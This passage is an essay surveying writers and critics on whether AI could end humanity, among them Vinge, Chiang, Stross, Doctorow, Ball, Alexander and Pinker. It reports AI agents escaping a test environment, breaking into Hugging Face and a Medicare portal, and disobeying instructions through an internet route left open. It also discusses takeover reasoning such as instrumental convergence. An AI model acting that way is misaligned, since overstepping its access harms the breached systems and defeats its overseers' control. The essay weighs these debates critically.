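Vinge's forecast still has four years to run. His argument about confinement has become easier to believe since 2026, when AI agents far less capable than the minds he described got out of OpenAI's closed test environment. His claim about laws is weaker, because it is a claim about politics and he doesn't examine any actual ban. Most governments have given up biological weapons, which also offer an advantage to whoever has them, although the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the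 treaty. That record suggests that governments sometimes break bans, but not that bans are pointless.

Vinge does not think people are entirely helpless. He says they will start the process and so have some freedom to set its "initial conditions", though he admits that nobody may know which conditions are right. He favours what he calls intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building separate minds. His suggestions include letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and designing software that artists can guide as they work.

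### Cameron on war and Brin on rivalry

James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote *The Terminator*, is the most quoted film-maker on the subject. When CTV News asked him in 2023 about the warnings from leading AI scientists, he said he shared their concern and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." He said people should look at who is building the technology and why, arguing that a company that builds it for profit is "teaching greed" and a military that builds it for defence is "teaching paranoia".

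James Cameron considers weapons the biggest danger. TheWrap's *James Cameron Predicts 'The Equivalent of a Nuclear Arms Race'* reports his prediction that each side would build military AI because it expected the other to do so, and that computers might then fight too fast for people to intervene or de-escalate. In August 2025, while planning a film about Hiroshima, he told *Rolling Stone* that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if AI were joined to weapons systems, including nuclear ones. According to The Blaze, he also named superintelligence as one of three existential threats, alongside nuclear weapons, and hoped that people would be smart enough to "keep a human in the loop".

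In the scenario Cameron described to journalists, people hand the decision to machines because they are afraid of being too slow, whereas in *The Terminator* the machine decides on its own to exterminate people. His scenario doesn't require a machine that is superintelligent or has its own goals, so someone who doubts both could still share his worry. But his remedy of human approval conflicts with his premise. If the fighting is too fast for people to follow, an officer who has to approve each strike will either lose the battle or approve everything.

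The A.V. Club notes that Cameron joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024 and has been learning to use generative tools for his films. His board seat gives him an interest in AI's success, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as hostility to the technology. However, a warning about military AI does little harm to a company that makes image software.

The American novelist David Brin told the magazine Nautilus, which interviewed six science-fiction authors, that humanity "might be screwed" if developers create AIs that resemble feudal lords. If the AIs are separate individuals who compete to some degree, he thinks people could reward some of them for protecting humanity from the worst. He compares this to hiring a lawyer for protection against other lawyers. But rivals can also make deals at their clients' expense, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

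### Chiang's strawberry-picker

Ted Chiang, an American who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, thinks that fears like Vinge's reveal more about the people who hold them than about computers. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example that Elon Musk had given to *Vanity Fair*. The argument runs as follows:

1. In Musk's example, somebody gives an AI the task of picking strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more of them, and in the end it destroys civilisation to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. It bears nobody any malice.
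2. Superintelligence is such a poorly defined idea that other pictures of it are equally justified. It could be a genie that solves the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for people to understand.
3. Technologists nevertheless imagine something that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control. This is what every technology start-up wishes it could do.
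4. The strawberry-picker lacks "insight", Chiang's word for the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. Almost every adult has this ability. Corporations do not show it, because the market does not reward the people in charge for using theirs.
5. Technologists are used to corporations, so they assume that a superintelligent machine would behave like one. They have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

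Chiang concludes that the fear is sincere but does not reflect a real threat. He rejects the suspicion that technology companies spread it as a distraction, because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained the most from such a ploy, was complacent about AI. Chiang worries instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He finds it ironic that people want to align future machines with human goals when society never managed to do this with companies. He proposes a fairly mild remedy, in which governments regulate companies and companies reflect on the harm they do, and he does not ask anyone to abandon capitalism.

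### Whether the comparison refutes the risk

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts that companies and superintelligent machines would both pursue a narrow goal and ignore most of what people value, but he objects to using the resemblance as evidence. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he says, but no astronomer would take that as a reason to doubt that black holes exist. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) makes the same objection. He accepts that capitalism exists today and superintelligent AI does not, but calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude that only capitalism is dangerous.

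Alexander also distrusts the charge of projection, or attributing one's own traits to others. He thinks anybody can invent a plausible story like this about any belief, and gives a few absurd examples about physicists. He adds that the idea that AI is dangerous did not come from Silicon Valley. He credits its modern form to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. The idea itself goes back further, to Samuel Butler.

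Alexander and Häggström are right that a superintelligent machine could still be dangerous even if every founder in California were projecting. But the origin of a belief matters when people rely on someone else's judgement. Readers who took the danger seriously in 2018 only because Musk and Bill Gates did had some reason to reconsider after reading Chiang. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who dismisses global warming because Hollywood stars worry about it, and says the only difference is that people are already convinced of global warming. He leaves out why they are convinced. Anyone could look up a century of temperature records, and no comparable record existed for AI.

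The only premise that could refute the risk is that every picture of superintelligence is equally justified. If it were true, nobody would have reason to expect the strawberry-picker rather than the harmless mathematician. Researchers reject it because they think very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring more computers. A commenter on Alexander's post applied this to Chiang's mathematician, arguing that someone who cared only about theorems would have a use for the atoms in other people's bodies. That is an extreme case, but the mathematician would have reason to want more computing power than people might be willing to give it.

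Insight is a weaker safeguard than Chiang supposes. He assumes that a machine able to reflect would see that covering the planet in strawberries is a bad idea, but the machine would judge the idea by the standard it has, which is the number of strawberries. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose employees all know that people value friendships away from the screen, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This example fits Chiang's account of corporations but counts against his conclusion. If an organisation of people with insight can pursue a harmful goal for years, a machine could too, so the comparison makes the risk somewhat more plausible.

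Several of Alexander's commenters defended Chiang by saying that his subject was capitalism and that he used AI only to examine it. The essay is much stronger if read that way. But Chiang also wrote that the fears do not reflect a real threat, and nothing he says about companies supports that claim. His account is a plausible explanation of why the fear appeals to some rich technologists, though nobody has tested it.

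### Chiang since 2021

Chiang's other reasons for doubt concern what computers can do. In 2017 he pointed out that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, were useless for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs in a stranger's kitchen. In a later *New Yorker* article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", he examined the idea that programs might design ever better versions of themselves. Olsen describes the article in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* as an argument that some of AI's alleged dangers are unfounded. Chiang told *Time* in 2023 that a computer that makes itself smarter was "a really interesting story idea", but he found it "jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that would happen.

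The idea of AI improving itself is less jarring in late 2026, when AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), the testing organisation METR calculated that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text, one standard measure of such models, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Part of the loop that Chiang considered a story idea is now ordinary practice, though people still direct the work, so it is not the unaided self-improvement he doubted.

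Chiang's economic criticism of AI applies even if the technology is powerful. According to Pennington (2023), his 2023 *New Yorker* essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" suggests thinking of AI as a management consultancy, a faceless body working for capital, rather than as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Chiang asked what progress means if workers' lives do not improve, and what greater efficiency is for if shareholders get all the savings. Pennington finds some comfort in the metaphor because people can control a consultancy, but is alarmed that so much would then depend on the heads of a few technology companies.

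Chiang is equally critical of AI's enthusiasts. When the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling AI a universal problem solver, Chiang told an audience in Seattle that it was "mostly nonsense", according to GeekWire (2023). He said that climate change and wealth inequality were mainly problems of political will.

The novelist Charlie Jane Anders likes to write about conscious machines, as writers have since *R.U.R.*, because they are a good way to explore what a person is and how people abuse those who work for them. But readers now assume that any fictional AI is a comment on ChatGPT, and she worries that companies will use such stories to suggest that their products are about to think for themselves. In October 2026 she asked Chiang what to do about this. His answers, which she reports in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), were mostly about technique. A writer can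 set the story in the distant future, an alternate past or an invented world, or explain the machine's workings so carefully that nobody could mistake it for a language model. A writer can also make the hype the subject, for instance with an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

None of this is guaranteed to work, and Chiang told Anders that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". He also repeated the point of the McKinsey essay, that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it could help labour against capital. This harm is serious, but it is compatible with the fear of extinction, since a technology can be bad for workers now and more dangerous later.

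### Stross and the very old, very slow AIs

Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, says that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs", the first of which people built between 1553 and 1844. The law treats them as persons, they pursue goals, and they can replace any employee, including the chief executive. Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and digital rights campaigner, had already made the same comparison. Boing Boing (2017) groups him with Chiang and Stross as writers who think technology magnates project their fear of their own companies onto computers.

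Stross borrows the researchers' term "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach into them. He says Musk fears such a machine but runs companies that behave like one, since Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises payloads in orbit. Whatever its official goal, a company needs revenue to survive, much as an AI with almost any goal would need resources. Stross's most developed example is the car. Industries from oil to road-building have reshaped cities and laws to sell more cars, and accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect.

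Unlike Chiang, Stross asks what happened when people tried to control these machines. Regulation worked to some extent, and cars now have seat belts and crumple zones because governments required them. But industries capture their regulators, partly because hardly anyone else understands the technology, and laws arrive late. The European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people. Stross adds that regulation would be even worse at handling true AIs that change too fast for the law.

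That remark seems inconsistent with the rest of his position. Stross rejects the singularity as a reworked form of Christianity, with superhuman minds replacing God and uploading human minds to computers replacing heaven. In 2017 he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming, and expected instead tools that optimise themselves and that nobody understands. But if slow AIs have outmanoeuvred governments for two centuries, a fast one should be much more worrying, whether or not it resembles a human mind. His religious comparison has the same limitation as Chiang's devil. People may believe in the singularity for the same reasons that others believe in the Last Judgement, but Vinge's argument could still be sound.

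### Doctorow on the bubble

By 2026 Doctorow had shifted his focus from corporations in general to the finances of AI companies. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* takes its title from the theory of automation, in which a "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine. A reverse centaur is a person who has to serve a machine, such as a driver who takes orders from an algorithm.

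In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow explains why he thinks sensible executives exaggerate. Investors pay far more for shares in a company that is still growing. A company that has already won most of its market must therefore give investors a new reason to expect growth, or its share price will collapse. With AI, the reason given is that it will replace workers. Doctorow says $700 billion had gone into the bubble when he wrote his book, and $1.4 trillion by June 2026. He wants people to burst it soon because he thinks the crash will be worse the longer they wait.

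In *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, Doctorow separates the fear that AI can do a person's job from the fear that a salesman can convince the boss to replace that person with an AI that cannot do it. He thinks the second fear is reasonable, but tells critics to be careful about voicing the first because he thinks it helps AI companies raise money.

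Doctorow told the ABC that it was "just impossible" for developers to reach superintelligence by teaching more words to a "word-guessing program". He said a chatbot works by statistics and does not understand why a user might say they want a divorce. This is the weakest part of his case. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems began as word-guessing programs, so training a model to predict text evidently does not limit it in the way Doctorow assumes. They may still understand nothing about divorce, but the argument for extinction requires a machine that can plan, which it can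 do without understanding people in Doctorow's sense.

Much of what Doctorow says about war holds despite this objection. He calls military AI an "accountability sink", meaning something that people can blame for decisions they wanted to make anyway. If an army blows up a hospital, he wants whoever did it to face a war-crimes tribunal, whether or not an AI chose the target. He grew up fearing nuclear war and loved *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts one because it thinks it is playing a game. At the time, he feared a more mundane failure, in which an automatic system would mistake a flock of birds for missiles and launch a real attack in reply. He accepts that stories about a thinking machine may help people notice such systems, but he says the problem is the nuclear weapons themselves. Cameron would presumably agree that an automatic reply is dangerous, though he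 thinks AI makes the weapons even more dangerous.

Doctorow sees no need for a moratorium on AI and asks for respect for the Geneva Conventions as a bare minimum. Punishing the people responsible is a reasonable way to deter most misuse, but it doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to punish them. This part of his programme therefore depends on his being right that superintelligence is impossible.

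### Cautionary tales and road maps

Stross also blames his own genre. In November 2023 he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Willison (2023) quotes Stross as saying that the present resembles a bad cyberpunk novel because rich men read those novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) connects the talk with the AI Safety Summit that the British government had just held at Bletchley Park. It describes the summit as a meeting of marketing hype and the preoccupations of the Rationalists, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky.

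In his *Scientific American* article, Stross lists the billionaires' projects, among them Musk's plan to colonise Mars and the $10 billion that Zuckerberg spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. He also says American science fiction has carried an ideology since the 1920s, when Hugo Gernsback filled his magazine with stories that combined technology, capitalist success and the conquest of frontiers. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* and promoted Asimov, was a racist. Writers imitate earlier writers, much as a language model imitates the text it was trained on, and Stross thinks readers absorb the old assumptions along with the stories.

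The economics writer Noah Smith replied to Stross in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He finds hardly any Torment Nexuses on Stross's list, since novelists have usually treated space settlement and longer lives as good things. Fiction about AI includes friendly machines such as R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as HAL, and the people who build AI say they want the friendly kind. Smith also says Stross's two charges conflict, because either billionaires misunderstood authors who meant to warn them, or they understood right-wing authors and agreed with them. He doubts that the books gave billionaires their views. Readers can choose Ursula K. Le Guin over Robert Heinlein, so a billionaire who learns from science fiction that billionaires are wonderful probably believed it already.

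Smith is more convincing than Stross on most points, although he passes over the Metaverse too quickly. He says that fiction generally portrays virtual reality as a good thing, but *Snow Crash* is a satire, and Stross told Nautilus that nobody should build the future it depicts. The two charges could also both be true of different books. Smith's argument about causes is stronger. Stross shows that the billionaires read science fiction and have bad ideas, but he gives no reason to think that the reading produced the ideas. The novelist N. K. Jemisin, in the same Nautilus interviews, goes further than Smith. She says a person who wants to wreck the environment would have done so anyway, and that billionaires who cite a novel are using it to escape responsibility for their choices.

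Most writers on the subject still side with Stross. Boucher and McAvan (2026), who study how technology billionaires use science fiction, report general agreement that the problem is misreading. In *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang said that Musk and Zuckerberg had taken "exactly the wrong lessons" from what they read, perhaps because they were looking for a blueprint. The historian Jill Lepore, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), is interested in who gave the robots so much power, a part of the robot-apocalypse story that storytellers usually skip.

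For AI in particular, misreading is a poor explanation. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have admired Skynet, the hostile AI in *The Terminator*. According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff understood the warning well, and fear of a less careful rival gave them a reason to hurry. Boucher and McAvan quote the journalist Sam Freedman, who similarly thinks technology leaders treat the dystopias of their youth as prophecies of a world they must try to escape. A clearer warning could prevent a misreading, but it would not stop a reader who believes the warning and concludes that he should build the machine first.

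### Palmer and Liu on plot and inevitability

Some writers say that AI stories are gloomy because of the demands of storytelling. Brin says that optimism is much harder to dramatise than apocalypse, and Lois McMaster Bujold, a novelist whom Nautilus also interviewed, says that fiction rewards drama over "sensible, prudent problem solving". *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) has the fullest discussion, in a conversation between Ada Palmer, a novelist and historian of early modern Europe, and Ken Liu, who writes science fiction and fantasy. Palmer says that so many imagined futures contain an empire because an empire puts power in the hands of a few characters, which makes it dramatic and easy to write. She says it is much harder to write a novel about a republic with 52 interlocking offices, or about the European Union.

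The same preference may affect stories about AI. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a decision by a small committee in one company, and Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of one model. Real power over AI may be just as concentrated, in which case the plots are accurate. But a reader who has read only such plots will find it hard to picture control by dozens of regulators, courts and standards bodies, and could mistake that difficulty for evidence that such control cannot work.

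Palmer and Liu are more worried about talk of inevitability. Liu says that people who are transforming the world find it reassuring to call themselves agents of history, because nobody can blame them for what was going to happen anyway. Palmer says that "Great Forces" history, in which large forces drive events and nobody decides anything, encourages this. Historians have tried to move away from "Great Man" history, in which a few heroes decide everything, and many people have replaced it with the "Great Forces" version. She accepts that this version is useful for analysis, but says that as a description of the present it erases everyone's choices and helps people excuse their own.

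Their criticism applies to people who warn about AI as well as those who sell it. Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it. An executive who says AI will take most jobs whatever anyone does is also claiming inevitability, and Doctorow attacks that claim for the same reason. Palmer and Liu explain why somebody might want to believe in inevitability, but that does not make the belief false. The competition Vinge described is real. Whether governments can restrain it depends on facts people can investigate, such as how easily inspectors could detect a secret training run.

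Palmer and Liu also doubt that AI is as new as its makers say. When technologists ask Palmer whether the world has had six revolutions like Gutenberg's, ten years apart, she answers that it has had one, the computer, and that generative AI is its latest effect. Liu thinks managers spent a century or more preparing the way for AI to replace workers. Forty years ago a customer-service agent was a respected professional. Companies gradually reduced the job to reading from a script, which made it easy to replace the agent with a language model. This argument is persuasive for call centres but less so for mathematicians, whose work nobody had reduced to a script before AI systems began to do some of it.

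Beatrice Erkers, who conducted the interview, directs the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute, which tries to spread more constructive visions of the future. She wanted to know what human flourishing would look like and why people keep imagining empire and catastrophe. Palmer gave an example that suggests people misjudge which hopes are realistic. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch could imagine an end to war but not to plague, and humanity has since made more progress against plague.

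Hopeful stories are as easy to misread as frightening ones. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people and superintelligent machines live together in plenty, are among the most hopeful in science fiction. Musk named SpaceX's landing barges after ships in them, and Jeff Bezos also admires them. Chiang thinks Bezos has not noticed that the novels are openly socialist.

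## Critics who call AI extinction a myth, and the replies

Many critics try to explain why people fear that AI could end humanity. Some trace the fear to companies that profit from it, some to religion, and some to a habit of imagining human ambitions in machines. Most replies start by pointing out that any of these critics could be right about where the idea came from and the idea could still be true. Some AI researchers have a different complaint, that stories about hostile machines could help bring such machines about because companies train AI models on those stories.

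### A story that suits the industry

The British science writer Philip Ball published two essays in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In the first, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger are sincere, and blames journalists for not questioning them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence. He would rather see laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, for the view that talk of extinction can obscure such harms, whether or not anyone intends it to. He adds that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology able to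 wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

The second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine *Prospect* in October, goes further. Ball argues that centuries of stories about intelligent machines had prepared the public to believe the warnings, and that politicians and journalists have few means of questioning technologists' claims. In Ball's view, the companies took advantage of both by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which they now seem to believe themselves. Ball therefore thinks it is a mistake to answer Hubinger's 10 per cent with a lower number, because doing so accepts the industry's framing.

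Ball also questions who counts as an expert. He quotes a complaint by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and has long argued that people who promise miracles from AI and people who predict doom share an exaggerated idea of it. Ball gives two examples of experts who stray outside their field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, dismays cognitive scientists with his claims about machine consciousness. Demis Hassabis, another laureate, dismays drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

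This is a fair warning against deferring to people because they have won prizes. But no profession has experience of superintelligence, so readers who stop deferring to AI researchers have to examine the arguments themselves rather than defer to linguists or science writers.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. He mainly faulted critics, whose alarm made products sound more effective than they were. Cory Doctorow similarly warns people against saying that AI can do their jobs. But the charge of criti-hype holds only if the boasts are false. Someone who repeats a company's accurate description of a dangerous product and objects to the danger is not adding to the hype.

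Ball is most persuasive about responsibility. Newspapers wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal acting alone. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) makes a similar complaint about an OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal. He considers the real danger mundane and says the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) is more concerned with power. He objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

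Mitchell's account is compatible with a problem of control. The engineers left a route open, and the agents found it and disobeyed their instructions by using it. Better engineers would have closed that route, but people who fear loss of control expect more capable systems to find routes that good engineers miss. However, the incident is better evidence that companies are careless than that control is impossible.

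### Who gives the warnings

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, published the fullest reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on 15 October (Alexander, 2026). He considers three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies: advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, and obtaining rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three stories "clearly false".

He begins with people who have no such motive. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and would not sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

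Alexander then shows that some company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei discussed the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He asks for much the same thing in his September 2026 essay.

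Not everyone in the AI industry warns of extinction. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, attacks the warnings directly. If fear of extinction were simply good advertising, both companies would have good reason to encourage it.

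Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that companies invented the warnings to make money. It is weaker against Ball's argument, because Ball had already said that many of the believers are sincere. A company can still benefit from a belief that is older than it is, and a rich company can bring that belief to a much larger audience. But Ball's subtitle goes too far in calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", since his own essay mentions the earlier warnings of Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

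Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he means what he says, but not that he is right. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful have an unusually strong reason to start or join an AI company, so there would be many sincere believers at the top of the industry even if they were wrong. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to academics who have devoted their careers to AI.

### Apocalypse, ideology and the genetic fallacy

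In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected a new one to replace it, and believed the faithful would live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who are frustrated by the limits of the body, expect machine intelligence to transform the universe, and hope to survive as minds in computers. He also thought these promises helped researchers win prestige and money.

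His comparison fits hopeful writers better than frightened ones, because an apocalypse rewards the faithful. In the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, everybody dies, including the people who predicted it.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who promise paradise through AI and people who fear extinction share one ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements aim to enhance people, spread intelligence through space or do the most good over the very long run. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that these ideals inspired the race to build AI that can do anything. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which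 can be tested, instead of systems with no definite scope.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) objects to Bostrom's early definition of existential risk because it includes a failure to reach technological maturity. The definition could therefore put a fair and sustainable society that stopped advancing technologically in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who does not share Bostrom's hopes for the future has good reason to reject that classification. But the objection does not apply to extinction itself, since people do not need to be transhumanists to want humanity to survive.

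The best reply to the rest of this criticism is that it risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results, and the dream wasn't evidence for or against it. Similarly, someone could get the idea of machine takeover from the Book of Revelation and still be right.

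In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski rejects Bostrom's conclusion. He recalls that in 1945 physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether nitrogen nuclei could sustain a reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski takes a similar approach to Bostrom's argument. Although he calls the computer that takes over the world a staple of science fiction, he sets out the premises the argument needs and disputes them.

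Nobody can do a calculation like that for AI, and here the critics of ideology have a point. The physicists knew the laws of nuclear reactions, but people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have to rely heavily on judgement, which the ideas of the people around them can easily affect. That is a reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones from people who move in optimistic circles.

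Barnett and his co-authors complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text for them to respond to, and they call its stories unfalsifiable in the title of their essay. Accusing them of the genetic fallacy does not answer this objection, which is about how evidence affects a belief, not where the belief came from. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader reposted the essay, replied that Barnett and his colleagues were refusing to count any argument that was not empirical. Both sides have a case, because anyone who hopes to prevent extinction cannot wait to observe it, but the steps towards it can be observed, and people who issue warnings should say which observations would make them less worried.

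### Pinker, Alexander and the will to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who fear AI project human drives onto it. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate and accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reward clever put-downs and do little to establish the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence and denied having insulted Alexander, but still called most doom scenarios "preposterous" and listed four arguments against them.

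Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, said he would answer the four arguments, and called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker published a much longer response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November.

The argument about human drives is older than the quarrel. The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his view that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The argument runs as follows:

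1. Some people want to dominate others because natural selection shaped the brains of our species that way.
2. Intelligence is a different trait, the ability to work out how to reach a goal. The two happen to occur together in humans.
3. Engineers design AI, so it need not have the drives that evolution gave to people.
4. A highly intelligent machine would therefore not want power merely because it was intelligent.

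Pinker also disputes the scenario in which a machine turns everyone into paperclips. In an extract reproduced by ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power.

Most researchers who fear AI accept the four steps. They agree that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, which they call the orthogonality thesis, but add that intelligence would not make a machine kind either. They argue instead that a machine could try to take over because power is useful for almost any long-range goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a page on the Alignment Forum, made this reply to Pinker. Grba makes a similar mistake when he says that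 software would have no reason to adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose", since in Bostrom's argument domination is only a means to some other goal.

Pinker's claim about what a sophisticated society would build is harder to dismiss, because it concerns people rather than machines. If engineers never gave a single-minded system much power, instrumental convergence would matter far less. But companies are competing to give AI agents more to do. Even Grba, who has a low opinion of the field Bostrom founded, finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to systems they cannot adequately control.

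In their open letters, Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what intelligence is. In the first of his four arguments, Pinker said that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. He described an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will at some point exceed people. He cited studies of rats and primates in which individuals or species that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He said that language models show the same pattern, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets, often without special training in either.

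Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker disagreed. GPT-4 got such sums right. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

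Alexander was right about the trend and Pinker was wrong. Pinker's remark about experiments still matters for how fast a takeover could happen, because even a brilliant system may have to wait for cells to grow or a factory to be built. But that does not make people safe, because a machine would not need to be omniscient to out-plan people, who also have to learn by observation.

Pinker opens his November essay with the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* and points out that the year in its title was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that its authors' median estimates were later. He also reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). Robbins, who scores the contest in the voice of the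 novelist Ayn Rand, notes that despite the insults, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Pinker's third step is weaker for language models than for the machines people imagined when he first made the argument. A language model has no evolutionary past, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of people who want power and fear death, and it includes stories about AIs that turn on humans, such as HAL and Skynet.

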